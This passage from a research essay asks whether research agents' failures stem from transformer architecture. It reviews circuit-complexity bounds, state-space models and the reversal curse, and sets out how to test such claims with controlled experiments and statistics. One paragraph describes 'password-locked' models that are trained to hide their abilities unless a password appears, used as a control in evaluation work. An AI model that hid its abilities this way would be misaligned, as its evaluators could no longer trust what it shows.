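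Sikka and Sikka's example about routes depends on their stated rule that the verifier may not use precomputed bounds, heuristics or other approximations. Under that rule, a person or a conventional program would have to check the same 10¹⁷ routes. Without it, a standard exact method for 20 cities takes about 20² × 2²⁰ ≈ 420 million steps. A laptop can do this in seconds, and an agent can call the method as a tool. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. Multiplying two numbers confirms a factorisation that may have been very hard to find, and a proof checker can confirm a long proof line by line.

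Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, but they call this an intuition and leave the rigorous analysis for later. One reason they give is that each token still takes the same amount of computation, which the results on written steps counter. The other is that the token budget for reasoning is often far too small. That is true for some tasks, such as listing all strings of 60 tokens, which no feasible budget would allow even with a vocabulary of two. But this limit comes from the budget, and any other computer with the same budget would have it too. They also rely on the puzzle-collapse study, but the Tower of Hanoi failure it reported later disappeared when a model made one move per call.

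They concede that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". This largely answers their own claim, because an agent that calls one model hundreds of times, passing results from one call to the next, is a system of the same kind.

### Experiments that change the network

If a failure comes from the architecture, replacing the architecture while keeping the training the same should remove it. The main alternatives to transformers are recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a memory of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba are a recent type of recurrent network whose updates are simple enough to compute in parallel during training.

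Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, asked whether this kind of memory helps with tracking objects. They proved that common state-space models, including Mamba, also lie within TC⁰, so they have the same conditional limit as transformers even though they appear to carry a state from one token to the next. They then trained small networks of each type on sequences of operations and recorded how many layers each needed for more than 90% accuracy. One task used the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, and two comparison tasks used other 60-element systems that shallow circuits can handle.

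A conventional one-layer recurrent network learned the five-object task at every length tested, and so did a one-layer state-space model modified so that the input determines how the whole memory changes. Transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, as the theory predicts. This is close to ideal evidence for an architectural cause, because the task and training procedure were the same and a proof explains the difference.

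Transformers and Mamba also needed extra layers on one of the comparison tasks, which lies within TC⁰, so problems beyond the theoretical limit were not the only ones that required more depth. Training might have failed to find a shallow solution, or the shallow solution might require more layers than the networks had. The experiment could not have shown which failures were architectural without the theorem.

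A small change to an architecture can remove a limit. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi et al., 2024) studied models that multiply parts of their memory by factors between 0 and 1. With finite precision, such a model cannot determine whether a long string contains an even number of 1s. Multiplying by a positive factor can shrink a number but never change its sign. If the range includes −1, the model can flip the sign at each 1, and the final sign shows whether the count is even. Grazzi and colleagues extended the range in two models, Mamba and DeltaNet, and both could then learn the task. They also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters this way, and these kept their ordinary language ability.

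For copying text, transformers have the advantage. A memory of b bits has at most 2ᵇ states, so it cannot distinguish more than 2ᵇ different inputs. A random string of L letters from an alphabet of 26 requires about 4.7L bits, so a memory of one million bits can hold at most about 213,000 random letters, regardless of training. A transformer can look back at the original text and copy it piece by piece.

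In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) tested this with networks of about 160 million parameters. Transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 characters from far fewer examples than Mamba needed. After both had learned to copy strings of up to 50 characters perfectly, transformers copied longer ones much more accurately. The team also compared models already trained on the same large collection of text by having them look up a number in a phone book included in the prompt. With at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. The counting argument may not explain all of this, since a phone book with 70 entries is short. Some of the difference probably comes from how easily each network learns to retrieve text.

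Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with attention layers. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared its Kimi Linear design with a transformer trained by the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and used three recurrent-style layers for every layer of full attention. It scored higher overall than the transformer on tests of knowledge, reasoning and long texts. In 2026, the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that closely resembles its transformer Olmo 3 but replaces some of the attention layers with recurrent ones. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about half as many training tokens.

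Both comparisons show that architecture affects what a model learns from a given amount of training. But a transformer that needs twice the data to reach a score can still reach it, so they show a difference in efficiency rather than a strict limit. Neither comparison included a research-agent benchmark. A matched pair of models would have to fail differently on such a benchmark before anyone could attribute the agents' failures to attention.

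### The reversal curse

The apparent cause of a failure can be wrong. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then complete the sentence but not answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?". In one experiment, GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the question followed the order of the training text, and 0.1% of the time when the facts had appeared only in the opposite order. Using larger models or rephrasing the training examples did not help.

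The pattern also appeared with real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases but, given the parent, named the celebrity in only 33%. The same models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the failure concerned how they stored facts during training, rather than a basic inability of transformers to draw a trivial inference.

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) changed only the training text. They trained models on each passage in its normal order and again with the words reversed but names kept intact. The example above would become "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". The models were still transformers that learned to predict the next token, but they did far better on reversed questions. The reversal curse is therefore not an architectural limit, because training can find weights that avoid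 it.

Diffusion language models change the training objective instead. They learn to fill in missing words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA with 8 billion parameters and tested it on pairs of lines from Chinese poems. GPT-4o supplied the next line 83% of the time but the previous line only 34% of the time. LLaDA's scores were much more even, at about 50% forwards and over 40% backwards. The two models also differ in data and size, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the cause than the results from reverse training.

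| Experiment | Network | Objective | Order of the training text | Reversed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | Transformer, sees earlier words only | Predict the next token | One direction | Almost complete failure on invented facts |
| Golovneva and colleagues | Transformer, sees earlier words only | Predict the next token | Both directions | Much better |
| Nie and colleagues | Transformer, sees words on both sides | Fill in missing tokens | One direction | Nearly as good as forward questions |

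The original failure appears to have come from combining a left-to-right objective with text that gave each fact in only one order, and changing either appears to be enough to avoid it. However, *Understanding the Reversal Curse Mitigation in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that the objective cannot fully explain the improvement in diffusion models, because learning to fill the gap in "___ is B" does not directly teach a model to complete "B is ___". The paper attributes part of the improvement to the network, which uses the same weights for both directions, so learning one also strengthens the other. The architecture can therefore affect how severe a failure is even when the failure is not an architectural limit.

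### From small tasks to research

None of the four transcript studies from 2026 traced a research agent's failure to one of these theorems. The small tasks are useful because researchers can define them exactly, make them as long as they like and know every correct answer. Research work has none of these properties. It would be hard even to say which function an agent must compute to choose a good dataset, let alone prove that a class of networks cannot compute it.

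The most common failure in AutoResearchEval, leaving a known flaw unfixed, is particularly hard to explain with proofs about network architecture. A limit on what a model can compute in one pass might explain why it overlooked a flaw, but in these cases the agent had already written the flaw down.

Loss of context is a better candidate. When a scaffold replaces a long conversation with a summary, the agent has to continue from a record of limited size, much like a recurrent network. The counting argument then applies. A summary of 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold at most about 33,000 bits, so it cannot preserve every detail of a long run. But this limit comes from the scaffold, not the transformer, which could have used the full text if it had fit in the context window. The agent can also avoid the loss by saving what it needs in a file. The counting argument doesn't explain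 why an agent forgets its page limit either, because a summary has room for one short instruction.

Tracing a long program or keeping track of many changes to a set of files resembles the five-object problem more closely. If the sequence were long enough, a model that tried to predict the final state in one pass could run into the TC⁰ bound. Agents can usually avoid this limit by running the program or listing the files. An agent that guesses instead has failed to use a tool, and no theorem about circuits implies that this failure is unavoidable.

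Recent mathematics shows how little a one-pass bound can reveal about research ability. In 2022, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that, on standard assumptions, a one-pass transformer cannot compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square table of numbers. Anthropic's November 2026 proof of VP ≠ VNP concerns how hard the permanent is to compute, and establishing that result did not require an AI system to compute large permanents in one pass.

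## How to test a claimed architectural limit

No theorem covers work as loosely defined as research, so testing a claimed limit on research agents requires experiments. For example, AutoResearchEval (Fei et al.) claims that research agents cannot reliably check and revise their own work. It attributes this failure to the models, but it ran each task only once per agent and tested no remedies. A proper test needs a definition of the failure, a prediction from each explanation, and enough runs to tell the explanations apart.

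### A failure that researchers can count

In 82.5% of AutoResearchEval's runs, the agent found a serious flaw and left it unrepaired. In 502 of the 800 runs, the agent let a critical flaw through its review, and in 486 it left contrary evidence unaddressed. One unrepaired flaw can count toward all three figures. The rates are also per run, so an agent that found ten serious flaws in every run and had an 84% chance of repairing each would still leave at least one in about 82.5% of runs (1 − 0.84¹⁰).

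It is better to count individual flaws. Researchers could take a draft report that the same model wrote earlier, with its code and data, and plant one flaw that they know how to fix. For example, the abstract might give an accuracy that contradicts the results file. The agent succeeds if it removes the flaw from the report and files without breaking anything that was correct. Researchers should also record whether the agent mentioned the flaw, because overlooking a flaw and ignoring a known one require different remedies. They also need to define "reliably" with a number, such as repairing 90% of flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so some tasks should use agents' own mistakes, confirmed by experts.

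Zhang and colleagues suggest running simple scripts through a benchmark before any models. Here, one script would submit the draft unchanged and another would make the known repair. The grader needs fixing unless it fails the first and passes the second. They also require the scaffold to let the model make every decision the benchmark is meant to measure. A scaffold may therefore give the agent time to revise, but it must not point out the flaw.

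Four versions of each task show where the failure should and should not appear.

| Version | What the agent must do | Prediction if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the agent's own draft | Find and repair it | Few repairs |
| Same flaw in a colleague's draft | Find and repair it | Many repairs |
| Own draft, with the flaw pointed out | Repair it | Many repairs |
| Own draft without a flaw | Leave it sound | Few harmful changes |

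If the agent also fails on the colleague's draft, it has trouble with checking in general. If it fails even when someone points out the flaw, it may be unable to fix it. The test should also vary the amount of material, from one table to fifty files, so that proponents of an architectural explanation can predict the length at which the failure begins. A bad habit from training could show up in even the shortest drafts.

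### Predictions for five explanations

Researchers should write down their predictions before they run the experiment. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government-backed AI evaluators, recommends also drafting the report of results before testing the model. For this experiment, a "rise" could mean the repair rate goes up by at least 20 percentage points, and "no change" could mean it stays within 10 points of its original value. Any other result would be inconclusive.

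The table gives the predicted result of each intervention if the explanation on the left is the only cause of the failure. "Either" means the explanation is compatible with a rise or no change.

| Explanation | Regrade, dropping broken tasks | Swap the scaffold | Raise the budget | Fine-tune the model | Change the network, training matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader or task fault | **Rise** | Either | No change | Either | No change |
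| Scaffold | No change | **Rise** | Either | Either | No change |
| Budget | No change | Either | **Rise** | Either | Either |
| Training | No change | Either | Either | **Rise** | Either |
| Architecture | No change | No change | No change | No change | **Rise** |
| *A rise counts against* | *All but grader or task fault* | *Architecture* | *Grader or task fault, architecture* | *Architecture* | *Grader or task fault, scaffold* |
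| *No change counts against* | *Grader or task fault* | *Scaffold* | *Budget* | *Training* | *Architecture* |

Some cells are marked "Either" because interventions have side effects. A new scaffold might save files in the format that a faulty grader expects, and fine-tuning might teach a model to work around a bad tool. Two networks can also learn different amounts from the same data, as the comparisons of hybrid models with transformers showed, so a rise in the last column does not show whether the limit came from architecture or training unless fine-tuning has already failed to help.

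The first four predictions in the architecture row are all "no change", so an intervention that fails because it was badly executed will look like support for an architectural limit. The predictions in that row also apply only if the way of running the model stays fixed. If a new scaffold or a larger budget lets the model write out intermediate steps for the first time, a higher score refutes only a limit on models that cannot write out such steps.

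A failure may have several causes, so researchers can keep each improvement in place while they test the next intervention. They should rerun all the tasks each time, because rerunning only the failed ones would raise the score by luck alone.

### The order of the tests

The cheapest tests should come first. Each one that leaves the failure in place allows a somewhat stronger claim.

| Test | Main cost | Claim if the failure persists and testing stops |
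|---|---|---|
| Regrade | Expert time, no new runs | This agent fails on these tasks at this budget |
| Swap the scaffold | New runs and engineering | The model fails under every scaffold tested at this budget |
| Raise the budget | Longer runs | The model has a deficit at every budget tested |
| Fine-tune | Training data and access to the model | This training method does not remove the deficit |
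| Change the network | Several matched training runs | The deficit is common to both networks |

If the failure disappears in the last test, the result supports the claim that the network's design makes the difference under this training recipe, which is weaker than claiming a strict architectural limit.

A team can regrade a run only if it kept the trajectories, files and grader output. According to Shao and colleagues, a fault has distorted a score only if it changed the credit that the agent received, either by changing what the agent submitted or by acting entirely within the grader. Running the same task with and without the fault measures the distortion. If the team plans several interventions, it should also compare the unchanged agent with itself, which should show no difference, and include a change with a known effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in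 Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that included both checks.

The scaffold test should use a crossed design and include a serious attempt to elicit each model's best performance. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for a baseline, a pilot study, a search for egregious failures and a record of both positive and negative results. Evaluators often adjust a prompt until the score improves, so NAAIMES advises using separate tasks for tuning. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. A 100-task benchmark would then have only 20 to 30 tasks left for the comparison.

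METR's (2024) guidelines divide failures into "spurious" ones, which are easy to fix and are weak evidence about ability, "real" ones, which have no obvious fix, and tradeoffs, where a fix for one kind of task may harm performance on another. One example of a spurious failure is an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. METR expects fine-tuning or a reminder in the scaffold to fix this, which would suggest that the failure doesn't come from a deep limit on self-checking. METR lists forgetting the goal as a real failure. It calls these categories informed guesses and had not tested them.

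METR lets evaluators count a run with a spurious failure as a success. That makes sense for estimating what a dangerous model might do, but in a test for an architectural limit it would assume that the failure isn't architectural, which is the question being tested. The team should instead add the reminder and run the task again.

METR (2026) offers a good example of the budget test. When comparing scaffolds, METR was concerned that Claude Opus 4.5 had too few tokens under Claude Code, so it raised the allowance from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the model's time horizon.

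Fine-tuning also needs a control to show that the method can work. METR suggests testing an evaluation on a "password-locked" model, one trained to show its abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Researchers could lock a model's tendency to repair flaws, then check whether their fine-tuning restores it without the password. Success would show that the method can recover a hidden ability, though teaching a new one may be harder.

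### How many tasks and runs

Suppose that an agent repairs 50% of flaws and an intervention raises this to 70%. The number of tasks needed to detect the rise is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.20².

Here 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. V is the variance of the difference between the two arms for one task. If the arms are unpaired, V is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.46, and each arm needs about 91 tasks, which is more than the 75 in MLE-bench or the 39 in CORE-Bench v1.1.

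Running both arms on the same tasks helps because some tasks are hard for both. As Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows, pairing reduces V by twice the covariance between the two scores. Suppose that success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 before the intervention, and that each rate x becomes 0.4 + 0.6x afterwards. The covariance is 0.05, so V falls to 0.36. With K runs of each task in each arm,

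V = 0.013 + 0.347/K.

The first term comes from real differences in how much each task gains, and the second from luck in individual runs.

| Design | Tasks | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| Different tasks in each arm, one run each | 182 | 182 |
| Same tasks, one run in each arm | 71 | 142 |
| Same tasks, two runs in each arm | 37 | 148 |
| Same tasks, four runs in each arm | 20 | 160 |

Running each task several times reduces the number of tasks needed, but not the total number of runs. 142 runs would cost up to $2,840 at ResearchGym's limit of $20 per run, and could cost $426,000 at the shadow evaluations' allowance of $3,000 per run. The formula is also slightly optimistic for as few as 20 tasks, and a small set of tasks covers fewer kinds of flaw.

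Real benchmarks show similar gains. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over many answers.

Repeating evaluations helps much less when an intervention works on some cases and not others. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), models revised their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 in 27 independent series. The experiment could reliably detect average changes of about 6.4 points or more. Unlimited repeats would have lowered that threshold only to about 5.9 points, and nine more evaluations of every version would have cost about $145,000.

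A few runs of one task cannot reliably rank agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of model and scaffold 52 times each on a single machine-learning task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

The evidence can look stronger than it is if researchers treat related results as independent or don't correct for running several tests. Five flaws planted in the same paper, for example, do not give five independent results. Miller found that accounting for such clusters can triple the standard error. If researchers test five interventions that do nothing, each at the 5% level, they have about a 23% chance of at least one false positive. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes corrections for both problems.

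### When nothing seems to change

Suppose an agent attempts each of 40 tasks once with an intervention and once without it. With the intervention, it repairs ten flaws that it otherwise left in, but leaves in six that it otherwise repaired. The repair rate rises by 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9 to 29. The rise is not statistically significant, but the data fit a 20-point improvement as well as they fit no improvement. Treating this result as "no effect" would wrongly turn it into evidence for an architectural limit.

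METR compared its own scaffold with Claude Code and Codex. In resamples of the data, Claude Code came out ahead of METR's scaffold 50.7% of the time with Opus 4.5, and Codex came out ahead 14.5% of the time with GPT-5. METR reported no significant difference and concluded that the choice of scaffold "doesn't make a huge difference". That may well be right, but to show it, METR would need to say how large a difference counts as huge and whether the data rule out one that large.

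Equivalence testing does this. Researchers choose a margin m in advance, then run two one-sided tests, one of whether the effect is below +m and one of whether it is above −m. If both succeed, which happens when the 90% interval lies entirely between −m and +m, they can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. For 80% power when the true effect is zero, they need

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × V / m².

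If the intervention changes nothing and success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, V is 0.333/K. With a margin of 10 points, the test needs 286 tasks with one run per task in each arm, or 72 tasks with four. Both designs take about 570 runs, four times as many as detecting the 20-point rise. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of runs. If only an improvement matters, one of the two tests is enough, and it needs 207 tasks with one run per task in each arm.

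Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.84 in place of 1.28 for the two-sided version. This gives only about 60% power, because both tests have to succeed, so the sample sizes should be about 39% larger. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) set a margin of 2 points and found that the ReAct scaffold had a significant effect on safety scores, but one within that margin. Only 4 of the study's 12 scaffold comparisons on individual benchmarks passed the equivalence test, however, so one cannot assume that swapping scaffolds is harmless.

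The margin must also be smaller than any effect that a rival explanation predicts. *The Deterministic Horizon* supports a claimed limit on reasoning partly with an equivalence test that has a 5-point margin. The rival explanation, that models merely prefer not to do the work, predicts an effect of 5 points or more. The paper acknowledges that passing the test therefore does not rule out an effect right at that threshold. The test also relies on only three run-level averages per condition. Comparing results on each of the 5,000 problems across conditions would have been stronger and needed no new runs, but the team had not linked those results.

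### Practical obstacles

Researchers can't run the last test on closed models, and they can run the fine-tuning test only as far as the developers allow. METR estimates that a small, experienced team could follow its elicitation guidelines within a month, but thinks access to the weights or more flexible fine-tuning would probably produce significantly better agents. Researchers can run the whole plan on open models, but they would have to show that the result also applies to closed ones.

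Many models also work better with a particular scaffold. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better with the simple ReAct scaffold, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. Under Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user. A swap can therefore lower a score for reasons unrelated to self-checking. The crossing should include at least one scaffold that suits each model. The team should identify that scaffold on the tuning tasks, because picking the best of several final scores would favour lucky runs.

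Matched training is expensive mainly because each design needs more than one run. Seventy-one tasks can give a precise comparison of two trained networks, but they cannot show whether a difference comes from the design or the random seed, because the sample size for that question is the number of networks. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared slightly different ways of directing text to a network's specialised parts. Two seeds of one design differed by 0.013 in loss, a measure of prediction error. With an equivalence margin of 0.02, five of the ten pairs of designs were equivalent, and with a margin of 0.03, all ten were. The paper also included a design that differed clearly from the rest, which showed that the test could detect a real difference.

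Nobody can try every training method. METR acknowledges in its guidelines that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might bring large gains within a week. It asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically. A claim of an architectural limit based on failed training needs the same qualification.

A proof would remove that qualification, but only for an exactly defined task. The simplest part of checking a report is deciding whether its numbers match those in the results file. A shallow circuit can do this, so the known bounds on a single pass give no reason to think a transformer cannot learn it.
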